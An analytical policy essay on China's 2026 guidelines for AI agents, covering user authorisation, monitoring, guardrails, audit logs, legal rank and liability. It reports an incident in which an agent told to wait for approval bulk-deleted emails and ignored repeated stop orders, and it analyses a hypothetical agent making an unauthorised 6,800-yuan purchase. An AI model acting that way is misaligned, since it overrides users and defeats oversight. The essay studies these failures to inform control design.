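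Developers know best what their software can do, but they have a reason to keep the list of user-only decisions short, since an agent that finishes its tasks without interruptions is easier to sell. Users know their own preferences, but few would review hundreds of possible actions before letting an agent book a flight. Developers will probably set defaults that users can adjust.

The word "exclusively" limits how far such adjustments can go. If users could delegate any user-only decision to the agent, all of these decisions could become authorised decisions, and the first class would have no fixed members. Someone other than the user must therefore be able to set at least part of that class. Developers or regulators would then be deciding what people may not delegate, even in their own affairs.

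Yicai's commentary points out that agents help older people register at hospitals and help people with disabilities use complicated screens. A rule that required a blind traveller to operate an airline's cancellation page personally would do more harm than good. Item 6 does not require this if the user-only class covers only the choice, because the agent could then operate the page once the traveller had decided to cancel.

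Companies that use agents also have to sort decisions. In June 2026 the lawyers Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi published *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, an article on where businesses should place approval points before high-risk actions. Two companies using the same agent could place those points differently, and both could say they had followed item 6.

An outside body could check how a developer has sorted the decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and a government agency, non-profit organisation or company would test it. A new tool or working environment would require a new certificate, because either can affect when the agent asks for approval. Item 12 of the guidelines encourages third-party testing of agents, including their compliance. It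 does not mention the sorting, but testers could examine that too.

### How specific an authorisation must be

The effect of the ban on exceeding an authorisation depends on how clearly the user has set the limits. Even a specific limit, such as the traveller's budget of 5,000 yuan, does not settle whether the agent may spend 4,950 yuan on a non-refundable ticket with two stops. A vague authorisation is harder to exceed, so a developer could comply with the ban by asking users for very broad consent.

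Meng observes that this kind of consent is already common. Users often only grant system permissions, and the agent may then read documents and passwords they never mentioned. This treats a permission as an authorisation. Yicai's commentary likewise warns that a single blanket authorisation may not match what a particular task involves. It proposes requiring users to authorise a task explicitly and specifically, for example by asking for a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou tomorrow morning, though even this example doesn't specify a price.

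*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, sets a much stricter standard. An approval covers one exact effect in one exact situation, never a goal, and the software checks the conditions again when it acts. If the traveller approves a payment of 1,180 yuan for the nine o'clock flight and the fare rises to 1,260 before the agent pays, the approval no longer applies and the agent has to ask again. By this standard, "book me a flight for under 5,000 yuan" does not count as an approval, because it only states a goal.

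Such exact approvals are suitable for paying or cancelling, but they would be tiresome for every small step. Several proposals look for something in between:

- 虎嗅网 describes authorisations written as data that software can enforce, with fields for the person who gave them, the budget and the expiry date. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent never receives more authority than the first one had.
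- Liu and Zhu (2025), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, propose a way for people to delegate actions to agents in fine detail and for others to verify that they did so. Both authors work at the technology company Alibaba. Their text is a working draft for the body that sets internet standards, so nobody has to follow it.
- Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, consider permissions indispensable to user control but find conventional permission systems unsuited to agents. They studied what influences people's permission decisions, in order to automate part of the work with machine learning.

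Automated permissions would spare users many questions, but they are hard to reconcile with item 6. If software predicts that the traveller would share a passport number with a certain airline, and the agent then shares it, the traveller has not authorised that step. One could argue that the traveller authorised the prediction system in advance, but that is again a very broad authorisation, and the traveller would need a good way to correct the system's mistakes.

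### Who the "user" is

Item 6 doesn't define "user." The owner of a phone is clearly the user of its travel agent, but the guidelines also promote agents in many settings where one person operates the agent and its work affects another.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be a person or another AI system. An AI travel agent that asks a hotel-booking agent for a room is the booking agent's user. This definition is useful to engineers, but under item 6 it would give software the right to know and the final say. The guidelines describe their approach to security as people-centred, so the three authorities can hardly have meant that. The person at the start of the chain has to keep both rights, however many agents are involved.

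Inside a company, that person can be hard to find. CBINEWS describes agents that serve a whole team, or that keep running after the employee who set them up has left. The employee's authorisation may then remain in the system although nobody at the company remembers giving it. The company could name a successor or make the team responsible, but item 6 requires neither.

In government offices, an agent's decisions can also affect people outside the organisation. Item 29 promotes agents that assist with administrative approval. Suppose someone applies for a permit to open a noodle shop, and the district office's agent marks the application as incomplete. The official who works with the agent is its user in the ordinary sense, and so has the right to know what the agent decided and can overrule it. Item 6 gives neither right to the applicant, whose business depends on the outcome.

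The official's control may also be limited. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), written with the NDRC for the government sector, urge lower-level governments to use the same systems as higher levels. If a province chooses and configures the agent, the district official can correct its decision about the noodle shop but probably can't change which decisions it makes alone.

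Applicants have some protection under another law. Meng compares item 6 with the rules on automated decisions in the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 24 of that law allows individuals to refuse a decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests if an organisation makes it by automated means alone. Item 6 instead protects the person in charge of the agent. The two can conflict, because once an official signs off on the agent's result, the office can argue that the decision was not fully automated, even if the official barely looked at the result.

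Treating everyone affected by an agent as its user would not help. In the courts, for example, item 30 calls for agents that assist judges throughout a case, including by organising case materials, reviewing evidence and generating legal documents. A defendant should not have the final say over how the court's agent reviews the evidence. The defendant needs a judge who actually makes the decision, an explanation he or she can understand, and a chance to appeal. Item 6 provides none of these, and the rights it gives users would not suit a defendant.

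The judge is the more natural user, but a judge may not delegate freely either. In May 2026, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research partners published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to agents in the judicial field. The guide stresses that agents only assist, and warns that core judicial powers could pass to them improperly and be "hollowed out" (空心化). A traveller can let an agent choose a flight because that choice is the traveller's own, but a judge decides cases with a power entrusted by law. The law therefore has to determine the user-only class in court, whatever the judge would prefer.

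Even a judge who makes every formal decision can lose some control. An agent might review 400 pages of bank records and present the twelve it selects as relevant. The judge still decides the verdict, but has no practical say over the other 388 pages without knowing how the agent chose. The right to know matters more here than the power to overrule, and it would have to cover what the agent left out.

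Meng offers a broader interpretation based on item 10's call for joint review, in which the humans with ultimate control include, but are not limited to, the agent's actual user. A hospital's safety officer could then stop an agent that a doctor was using to prepare a treatment plan. This makes sense for emergencies, but it leaves open who prevails when the doctor and the safety officer disagree, and again neither of them is the patient.

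### The case for later standards

The three authorities had good reasons not to settle all this in May. The guidelines cover phone assistants, factory software, court systems and robots, and no single list of actions could suit them all. A detailed list would also have reflected the products of early 2026 and might soon have become outdated. One of the guidelines' principles, in Sinocism's translation, is to proceed "from the easy to the difficult and step by step". Item 3 outlines a planned system of standards for agents, with mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security.

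More detailed documents followed. According to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, TC260 issued security guidance on 1 July for individuals and organisations that deploy and use agents. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, 私隱專員公署 (2026), based a checklist on it in August, with separate columns for organisations and individuals. Xinhua reports that MIIT's November notice calls for stronger management of permissions, users' rights and the way agents carry out tasks on phones, tablets and wearable devices.

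Engineers writing later standards can work out how specific an authorisation must be for a payment or a cancellation, and revise the answer as products change. Standards are less suited to deciding what an applicant or a defendant should be able to demand when a public body uses an agent, because that is a question about rights, and a technical committee on cybersecurity is not an obvious body to decide it. Item 3 does not name courts or administrative approval among its examples of fields for mandatory standards. Until somebody sets rules for these two fields, each office that introduces an agent, or the supplier that configures it, will decide in practice who counts as the user.

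## May 2026: how agents are to be watched, stopped and traced

Users can overrule an agent only if they know what it is doing and can stop it. Items 2, 7, 8 and 10 of the guidelines address this through monitoring tools, built-in rules, records, permissions, and joint review by people and software. These measures all serve the document's first principle, safety and controllability, and they give much of the control to someone other than the user.

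### The wording of the principle

In the Sinocism translation, the principle treats the "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of agents as bottom-line requirements" for development. In Chinese policy language, a bottom line (底线) is a minimum that other goals may not override. The requirements apply throughout research and development, deployment and 推广, which Sinocism translates as "promotion" and Geopolitechs as "commercialization". The official who explained the guidelines for the Cyberspace Administration of China spoke of "product promotion" (产品推广), so the last stage includes bringing an agent to market. The principle therefore also covers companies that sell agents built by others.

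The principle has the word "controllable" (可控) in its name but does not explain what controllability consists of or who exercises it. The later items explain both, and they concern directing and stopping agents, not independence from foreign suppliers.

The stated purpose is to guard against "systemic risks", another term the guidelines leave undefined. Zhao Jingwu (2026), in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a commentary in the newspaper Legal Daily, argues that wider use of agents makes any harm more likely to spread through the whole industry and reach huge numbers of users. Economic Daily's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026) adds that a flaw in one place could set off a chain reaction across networks and industries, because agents can act on other systems by themselves.

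Individual users can't easily notice this kind of risk. Suppose a shopping agent misreads a discount and overpays by 30 yuan. Its user may never notice, but if the same version makes the same error on a million phones, it costs users 30 million yuan in total. Only someone who can see many agents at once would spot the pattern.

### What the four items ask for

The table lists the measures. Only item 10 states that people and machines should act together. The other entries in the third column are based on how such controls usually work.

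| Item | Measure | Who acts while the agent runs | What the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tools to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour | Mostly a program, though a person can step in | Development of the tools |
| 7 | Embedded rules and behavioural guardrails | A program | Development of the technology |
| 7 | Verifiable and traceable records of behaviour | A program writes them, and people consult them | Exploration, for key uses only |
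| 8 | Permission management | A person sets the limits, and a program enforces them | Research |
| 10 | Joint review, interception and blocking | Both | Stronger capabilities |

None of these items requires a named party to install a particular control by a particular date. Item 6 is firmer than the items on intervention because it calls for ensuring that users keep the final say, while the others mostly call for developing the technology that would make this possible. The emphasis on engineering lasted beyond May. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes China as stressing technical controls for agents while American leaders debated slowing the most advanced AI.

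### Discovering, blocking and recovering

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked OpenClaw to check a mailbox and told it not to do anything without approval. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue ordered it several times to stop, without effect, and had to rush to the computer and end the process by hand, according to IT168's *智能体进了业务，安全如何跟上？* (2026), which draws on press reports.

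Both the original instruction and the orders to stop were messages that the agent's AI model had to interpret and follow. Ending the process worked because it did not depend on the model. The tools in item 2 are useful to the extent that they also work from outside the model.

Item 2 names two detection tools. One detects adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. The other detects abnormal behaviour, such as fifty deletions in a minute by an agent that is only supposed to read. IT168 describes a commercial system from the Beijing start-up 京信万维 that checks an agent's inputs, decisions and actions in three stages. Fixed rules catch known dangers, a second program analyses the meaning of the text, and a large AI model judges the hardest cases. The company combines them because rules alone miss too much and running a large model on everything would be expensive.

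A company also has to know which agents it has, because monitoring software can't raise an alarm about an agent that isn't connected to it. According to a survey by the magazine Caijing, cited by IT168, one large manufacturer built 13,000 agents in the first quarter of 2026, as part of a trend driven by frontline staff making their own.

Once the software finds a problem, it can intervene by pausing the agent or asking the user what to do, or it can block the action. In Yue's case, blocking would have meant refusing the delete command or cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox. Recovery would mean restoring the emails and removing whatever caused the mistake, such as a false entry in the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent might delete them again.

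Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can also do harm. An agent moving a meeting might cancel the old room before booking the new one, and a block between the two steps would leave the user with no room. A good blocking tool needs information about which steps belong together and whether it is safer to finish them or reverse the first.

Item 2 covers "non-compliant" behaviour (非合规行为), which is narrower than behaviour the user dislikes. An agent breaks no rule by choosing an affordable hotel that the user finds ugly, but it arguably breaks item 6 if it books the hotel without permission. A monitoring program can detect the unauthorised booking only if it has a record of what the user authorised.

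### Guardrails and permissions

Item 7 mentions embedded rules and guardrails without explaining the difference. Engineers might put a rule inside the agent, through its training, its standing instructions or its code. A guardrail is more often a separate program that checks the model's input and output. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw integration guide* explains that a separate program is useful because it is hard for a model to defend against hidden instructions, data leaks and malicious commands on its own. The company's product checks the user's input and the model's output in real time and blocks threats it detects, without needing a person present.

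According to the Geopolitechs translation, these rules should keep agents lawful in "public, private, and specialized environments". One set of rules would probably not work for all three, because a cleaning robot may reasonably film the floor of a railway station to find its way, but filming a bedroom for the same purpose is a serious intrusion.

Permission management, under item 8, limits what an agent can do without requiring a program to judge whether an action looks suspicious. If Yue had given OpenClaw a login that could read and label emails but not delete them, the mail server would have blocked any deletion the agent attempted. Item 8 also covers research on encryption, attack detection, the protection of personal data and methods of testing agents' security.

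Industry had fairly detailed designs by June. Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026) describes a guide for AI assistants that Xinhua's website produced with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others. Under the guide, an agent uses tools through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and other software, and gets only the access it needs. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, and a person reviews high-risk operations. In financial services, a person must review operations involving money.

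A gateway controls only what passes through it. Frost & Sullivan's *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) describes "invasive" agents that read a phone's screen and imitate the user's taps instead of using the connections that apps provide. An app may be unable to distinguish such an agent from its owner. If the agent can press any button on the screen, it can make a purchase even when the owner has authorised it only to compare prices.

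### People and programs in one review

In the joint review that item 10 calls for, software would probably check every action, let ordinary ones through, stop those that clearly break a rule and hold doubtful ones for a person. Zhu Dianjun, a vice-president of Tencent, describes a similar system in Science and Technology Daily's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). Zhu says people can monitor Tencent's agents, intervene and order them to stop at any point, while software automatically intercepts high-risk operations. A cybersecurity vice-president at Siemens argues in the same article that the amount of human supervision should depend on the risk of the task.

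Speed is one reason for this division of labour. Zhao Jingwu notes that an agent under an attacker's control can search for weaknesses, try passwords and write fraudulent emails without tiring, while defenders still rely on people. A person who has to approve every response will be too late. Economic Daily reports that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering therefore wants security work to shift from making repairs afterwards to giving warnings beforehand and blocking actions while they are under way.

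The reviewers in item 10 are not necessarily users. The item aims to prevent systemic risks and to stop anyone using agents for automated attacks, privacy violations, false information or online fraud. A user committing fraud would not intercept it, so the reviewer in that case would have to be an employee of the platform, much like a content moderator, and would be checking the user as well as the agent.

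### What a record can prove

Item 7 suggests exploring blockchain as a way to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable. The basic technique is a log in which every entry carries a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the new record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, hₙ is its hash and H is the function that calculates it. If somebody alters record 40, its stored hash no longer matches. To hide the change, they must recalculate that hash and every later one. A company with the only copy of the log could do this. On a blockchain, several organisations hold copies, and the altered version would differ from theirs.

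Suppose an office agent pays a supplier 8,600 yuan, and the log contains an approval followed by the payment. The log can prove that nobody has changed either entry since the other organisations received their copies, and that the approval was logged before the payment. If the approval is digitally signed, the log also proves which key signed it.

The log does not prove that its entries were true when they were written. A faulty agent can record a payment that never went through, and only the bank's own records would reveal the mistake. The log also does not rule out a second payment through another account that keeps no log. The key that signed the approval belongs to a particular manager, but the agent may have had access to it, or the manager may have approved the payment without reading the details. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid credential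 may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions somebody has authorised.

Actions are harder to trace to a person when agents delegate work to one another. IT168 notes that delegation can run through several layers, and that control over the authorisation can be lost on the way. The last agent's log might show only that another agent told it to pay. To trace the payment back to a person, an investigator would need matching records from every agent in between.

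Item 7 presents these records as a way of preventing major risks, but a log can do that only if somebody reads it in time or expects to be punished because of it. The item also limits the records to "key application scenarios", whereas the user's right to know under item 6 applies to agents in general. For a shopping assistant, a simple list of actions that the user can understand would probably be more useful than a blockchain.

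### Control in three hands

The guidelines divide control of an agent among its user, the company that develops it or runs its platform, and the regulator. In a hospital, for example, regulators could decide whether agents may help with diagnosis. The developer could build the agent so that it cannot send a prescription by itself, and monitor it for errors. The doctor, as the user, would have the final say only on whether to follow the agent's suggestion for a particular patient.

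The division makes sense because the principle is meant to prevent systemic risk, which users can't do alone. The doctor knows the patient but can't see that the agent is making the same mistake in forty other hospitals. The developer may see that pattern but doesn't know what this patient needs. Item 11 lets regulators keep an agent out of a sensitive sector and provides for filing, testing and recalls, but regulators can't supervise each consultation.

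How much control each party has also depends on where the agent runs. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry body, noted in its guide to OpenClaw-type agents that most leading Chinese AI and cloud companies offered ready-made or hosted versions. A hosting company can cut off an agent that misbehaves. People who install the open-source version on their own computers may have to provide the guardrails, logs and off-switch themselves.

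### When a platform blocks what the user has authorised

Suppose a woman authorises her agent to transfer 20,000 yuan to her son's new bank account, and the platform's fraud filter blocks the payment. The agent stayed within her authorisation and the decision was hers, but the platform has not clearly violated item 6, which does not require anyone to carry out everything a user authorises. On this reading, the user's final say is closer to a right to veto an agent's actions than a right to command them.

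That is a sensible result if a fraudster is posing as her son, and item 10 mentions online fraud. If the account really is his, she can still make the transfer herself at the bank, as long as the platform promptly tells her that it blocked the payment. Finding out a week later would be more than an inconvenience for her.

Platforms can also have commercial reasons to block an agent. Frost & Sullivan explain that screen-reading agents shift control over users' traffic from apps to the phone's system, which has created conflict between platforms and agents. A shopping platform might block an agent because it leaks passwords or because it keeps finding lower prices elsewhere, and cite security in both cases. Item 13 encourages "fair and reasonable" platform rules and user agreements that set out each side's rights, but it gives users no procedure for challenging a block.

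A workable distinction is between refusing an action and substituting another. A platform that refuses a payment leaves the user free to make it some other way. But if the platform has the agent pay a different seller that it considers safer, it takes over the user's decision, which is very hard to reconcile with item 6.

Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, and the CAC official named privacy leaks as one of the main risks of agents. To notice that an agent is deleting the wrong emails, a platform may need to see which emails it opens. Running the monitoring software on the user's own device would reduce the privacy risk but make it harder for the platform to spot an error that affects many users at once.

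### TC260's practice guide

TC260 gave more practical advice in its *Security Guidelines for the Deployment and Use of Intelligent Agents*, issued on 1 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the committee consulted on a draft from 31 March to 15 April. The draft covered only "OpenClaw-type" agents, while the final guide's title refers to agents in general. The work therefore began more than five weeks before the May guidelines, in response to OpenClaw rather than to item 6.

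Freshfields' *Agentic AI security risks* (2026) reports that the draft advised individuals to give an agent the minimum permissions necessary, require manual approval for high-risk actions, watch for unusual activity and cap the resources the agent can use. It advised companies to keep a central register of approved agents, scan their networks for unapproved ones, and log and review everything the agents do. The advice on manual approval goes further than item 6, which creates a class of authorised decisions but does not place high-risk actions in it.

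MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) summarises the final guide, which calls for a security assessment before agents are used and "hardening" before they are deployed. Hardening usually means closing unnecessary connections and replacing unsafe default settings. Strict permission controls should apply for as long as the agent operates. For example, an agent that needed the company's accounts for an audit in March should not still have access to them in June. MLex's summary does not mention manual approval, so that advice is confirmed only in the draft.

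The guide also calls for the secure erasure of all data when an agent goes out of service. This is hard to reconcile with the permanent records that item 7 proposes. One solution is to put only hashes of the records on a blockchain and keep the records in storage that the company can erase. After erasure, the hashes would still show that the records existed, but not what the agent did.

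## May to August 2026: who answers for an agent and what can be enforced

A log can show that an agent exceeded its user's authorisation, but someone still has to be held responsible. Items 11 to 14 of the guidelines divide that work among regulators, independent testers, platforms and industry associations. These items do not set fines or specify who pays when an agent causes harm, so regulators and users have to rely on other laws for both.

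### Filing, testing and recall

Item 11 sets governance tiers according to where an agent works and what effects it could have. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", regulators decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls.

For example, a bank might use an agent to approve small loans. Filing would mean registering the agent with a regulator, probably with details of who built it and what it may decide. Testing could check whether it handles a taxi driver's irregular income sensibly. If one version turned out to reject self-employed applicants by mistake, a recall would require the developer to withdraw it from every bank using it.

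A recall prevents further mistakes, but it does not reopen the applications the agent has already rejected. AlgeriaTech (2026), a technology news site, describes recall as the ability to roll back an agent's actions, but Item 11 mentions only "product recalls", which normally means taking back the faulty product. A later AlgeriaTech article points out that, in practice, a recall requires the developer to know which version is running, have a log of what it has touched, and be able to shut it down.

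Item 11 does not name the sensitive sectors, so published lists of them differ. Item 3 lists healthcare, transport, media and public security as fields for mandatory standards, but Enterprise DNA's *China Just Created the World's First AI Agent Rulebook* (2026) presents those four as the sectors where filing is compulsory. Nair's *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework* (2026) leaves out the media and adds finance and the courts.

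Sector regulators can fill this gap, and in finance they have started to. China Daily reports that guidelines for banks and insurers, issued in June, define high-risk uses of AI for the first time. These uses include fund trading, credit approval, underwriting and settling insurance claims, so the guidelines would cover the loan agent.

In the Geopolitechs translation, item 11 has regulators apply filing, testing and recalls in sensitive sectors "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so it does not create the filing duty by itself. Some of those rules already exist. The law firm Reed Smith advises that regulators will probably treat a company that offers an agent to customers or suppliers as serving the public. The company must then file both its algorithm and its generative AI service. In practice, only companies with a presence in China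 can file.

### Self-assessment and reputation

For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, item 11 relies on self-assessment, information reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation. The developer of a note-taking agent would check its own product against the rules, and the store that distributes the agent could remove it if something went wrong. But office work also includes paying invoices and deleting customer records. Under item 11, potential impact matters as well as the setting, so a regulator could treat an agent that can do these things more strictly. The text does not specify how large the impact has to be.

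Item 12 encourages third parties to test an agent's functions, performance, quality and compliance. It calls for testing bodies to recognise one another's results, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test for every customer, and for published reports on how mature the technology is. The item does not require developers to submit their agents for testing, but a hospital could make a certificate a condition of purchase, which might give developers a stronger reason to do so than official encouragement.

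Under item 13, industry associations and large companies are to write their own rules on compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. Platforms are to define the rights and responsibilities of "both supply and demand sides" in their user agreements. This could help users if the agreement states plainly who bears which loss. But the supplier drafts the agreement and the user usually just accepts it, so the supplier can assign most of the risk to the user.

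Item 14 proposes credit evaluation, a system for rating companies in the agent business. Industry organisations would run it and could take "lawful disciplinary actions" over technology abuse, induced consumption, false advertising or the concealment of defects. The list does not include exceeding a user's authorisation, although "technology abuse" might cover it. Participation is voluntary, which is a serious weakness because a company hiding a defect has a strong reason not to join.

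A developer could lose a good deal of business over a bad rating or a failed test, but a user whose agent had made a wrong payment would not get any money back as a result.

### The legal rank of "implementation opinions"

Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) accurately calls the May 2026 guidelines a "policy framework". Chinese authorities issue "implementation opinions" (实施意见) to explain how officials and, less directly, companies should carry out a policy. Legally, they are normative documents (规范性文件), which rank below laws, regulations and departmental rules. Xie and colleagues describe China's AI rules as a mix of departmental rules and normative documents, built on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

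A document's rank determines which penalties it may create. The table follows the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, and leaves out local legislation.

| Rank | Issued by | Penalties it may create | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | All kinds | Personal Information Protection Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | All except those that restrict personal freedom | Regulations on network data security |
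| Departmental rule | Ministries and similar bodies | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines, where no law or administrative regulation covers the matter | Measures on human-like AI services |
| Other normative document | Many kinds of public body | None | The guidelines |

Article 16 of the law expressly bars documents in the last row from creating administrative penalties, so a fine in item 6 would have had no legal effect. Departmental rules can create fines, but the State Council generally caps them at 100,000 yuan (about $14,700). Reed Smith gives the same figure as the maximum fine for failing to meet China's AI and algorithm requirements, and adds that regulators can shut down a service or revoke a business licence.

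A regulator therefore can't fine a company for breaching item 6 alone, but it can if the same conduct also breaks a law or a departmental rule. It might also use item 6 to help interpret a vague legal duty, such as a duty to take necessary security measures.

Documents without penalties can also develop into binding rules. Lin (2026), a law professor in Singapore who studies AI in Chinese banking, recommends that regulators start with general principles, turn them into practical methods through pilots and handbooks, and eventually adopt rules with legal effect. AI Learning Hub's *China Just Issued the World's First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* notes, despite its title, that the guidelines are not law, but adds that Chinese frameworks tend to become law faster than people expect. A developer has some business reason to comply early, particularly because a general AI law is under discussion,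 but no legal duty to do so.

### What took effect on 15 July

The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* became enforceable on 15 July 2026. That month, a number of English-language websites wrongly reported that the guidelines on agents had become binding. *China Just Made AI Agents a Regulated Category* (2026), from nocode.tech, gives the Measures' date for the guidelines, stating that they "became enforceable on 15 July". *China AI Agent Rules* (2026), a blog post by Waxell, a company that sells control software for agents, also wrongly calls the guidelines the world's first binding requirements dedicated entirely to agents.

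The measures and the guidelines are different kinds of official text. The measures are an order, number 21, as the heading of City-Yuwa's Japanese translation shows. The CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the public security ministry and the market regulator published them on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. The CAC's press statement on the guidelines, which Sinocism reproduces in Chinese, uses the verb 印发 (to print and distribute), the usual one for policy documents. Digital Policy Alert records the guidelines as issued on 8 May. It also has a full legislative history of the measures, from the consultation that opened in December 2025 to their entry into force.

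The error probably began with an article that grouped the two documents. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao (2026) wrote for the International Association of Privacy Professionals that China had introduced three regulatory developments in July, on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI. Zhao's law firm, Rimon (2026), repeated the July date, although the guidelines dated from May and the human-like AI measures from April. Waxell's list of sources dates Zhao's article to 8 July and includes a 14 July post from the AI Governance Institute, whose headline gave the next day as the date the agent rules would take effect. Captain Compliance's *China Tightens the Reins on AI* (2026) covers the same three developments as Zhao and describes the guidelines as "also effective July 15".

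The mistake was easy to make because the three authorities behind the guidelines also signed the measures. It then spread without much checking. Waxell's post still contains two requests for a colleague to verify its sources. In its first article, published before July, AlgeriaTech did not mention a 15 July date and expected enforcement to begin by late 2026, but its later article gives 15 July as the date the guidelines take effect.

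The measures are binding and apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that the authorities were worried about emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users of companion apps. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists practices forbidden to providers, including encouraging self-harm, cultivating dependency and using emotional manipulation to induce users to make unreasonable decisions. According to Meng, providers must also carry out security assessments and step in when users show extreme emotions, and they may not offer virtual intimate relationships to minors.

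Some agents therefore acquired new legal duties on 15 July. For example, the provider of a companion app that also orders groceries for elderly users may not exploit their affection for the app to sell them more. An agent that only books trains and pays bills falls outside the measures.

### The risk table that is not in the guidelines

Articles also commonly report that the guidelines sort actions into three levels of risk and ban automation at the highest. According to AlgeriaTech's first article, the top level covers actions that are irreversible, exceed a financial threshold or disclose personal data, and an agent may prepare such an action but needs a person's confirmation to carry it out. Waxell puts financial transactions at the top level and says a person must approve each one beforehand, with the approval recorded in an audit log.

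The guidelines contain no such table. Item 6 has three classes, but it separates them by who decides and does not mention irreversibility or money. Item 11 concerns risk, but it has only two groups, sensitive sectors and lower-risk fields.

The table seems to come from mixing the two. In the week the guidelines came out, AI Learning Hub described a "three-tier risk classification" covering 19 industry sectors. The number three matches item 6, risk matches item 11, and 19 matches the number of uses in items 15 to 33, which the authorities want to promote. AlgeriaTech kept the three classes of decision but added its own criteria for the top one. In July, it credited Forbes with the idea that the classes depend on an action's consequences, and Waxell supplied examples for each level. Waxell had a commercial interest in this reading, because its software holds risky actions until a person approves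 them.

Sorting actions by their consequences is still sensible, but the difference between item 6 and Waxell's version matters for ordinary products. If a user tells an agent to pay the phone bill every month, item 6 lets the agent do so as an authorised decision. Waxell's version would require a new approval for each payment.

### One unauthorised payment

Suppose a man asks a phone agent to collect quotes for made-to-measure curtains and tells it not to buy anything. The agent can use his payment account because it already pays his phone bill. It chooses a shop and pays 6,800 yuan, and the shop cuts the fabric that afternoon.

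The agent has clearly exceeded its authorisation, but the guidelines do not give the user a claim for the money. Consumer law normally lets people return online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, but not goods made to order. He has to seek the money from the shop, the payment company or the agent's provider.

The shop has a fairly strong position. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated information system binds the party using the system. The shop would argue that the man used the agent, so the order is his. He could ask a court to cancel the contract under Article 147 of the Civil Code, which covers serious misunderstandings. The court would first have to accept that a mistake by his software counts as his own misunderstanding. Even then, he might have to compensate the shop for the fabric, since the shop did nothing wrong.

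Article 57 of the E-Commerce Law looks more promising, because it makes the payment company bear losses from unauthorised payments unless it proves that the user was at fault. But the article mentions such payments alongside lost or stolen passwords. Here the man gave the agent access himself, and the payment company would say it received a valid instruction. It is unclear whether giving an agent that access counts as fault. He should still report the payment at once, because the company must then act to limit the loss and is liable for any further loss caused by its delay.

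That leaves the provider of the agent, which may have tried to protect itself in its terms. Meng reports that some providers describe the user as a principal and the software as the user's legal agent, so that everything it does counts as the user's own act. This is a doubtful use of agency law, since software is not a legal person. It could also work against the provider. Under Article 171 of the Civil Code, an act beyond an agent's authority does not bind the principal unless the principal accepts it afterwards. Article 172 makes an exception if the other side had good reason to believe that the agent had authority, and the curtain shop might rely on it. The provider could hardly do so, because its product had received the instruction not to buy. A court can also strike down standard terms that unreasonably shift liability to the customer.

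The Personal Information Protection Law may offer more, particularly through its rules on consent. It treats financial account details as sensitive information, which a company may handle only for a specific purpose and, where it relies on consent, with separate consent. If the man agreed to the use of his details for his phone bill, using them to pay a curtain shop goes beyond that purpose. The law's best-known provision on AI, the right to refuse certain automated decisions, is better suited to people whose loan application a bank's agent has rejected than to a purchase by the user's own agent.

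The provider would then have to prove that it was not at fault or pay compensation. For serious violations, regulators can also fine it up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. These rules are probably the closest binding equivalent of item 6's ban on exceeding an authorisation. But a provider that obtained consent for "payment services" in general would have a better defence. And because the law protects personal information, a court might not accept that the price of the curtains is a loss from the misuse of data.

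The Cybersecurity Law matters mainly if an attack caused the payment, for example through instructions hidden on the curtain shop's website. Companies must have emergency plans for such incidents and, according to Reed Smith, report them to regulators within four hours. The law's Article 20, added in 2025, is about AI but would not help the man. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that it directs the state to support innovation and strengthen supervision, without setting detailed duties for companies.

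If there was no attack, he may also have to show whose mistake it was. The AI model may have misunderstood him, or the provider may have failed to block payments during a price comparison. A different company may have made the model, and the provider probably holds the logs. Reed Smith concludes that existing rules on agency, product liability and joint liability don't make clear who is liable when an agent goes wrong, and advises businesses to settle this by contract. A bank has lawyers to negotiate such a contract, but a man buying curtains can hardly do the same. His best chance is probably to claim that the provider failed to follow his instruction, with the data law as additional support.

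If he sues, the court may use AI to organise the logs, but a judge has to decide who pays. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI in the courts say that AI may never replace judges, however advanced the technology, and that judges remain responsible for their rulings. These are also "opinions" and set no fines, but they have authority because the highest court addressed them to lower courts.

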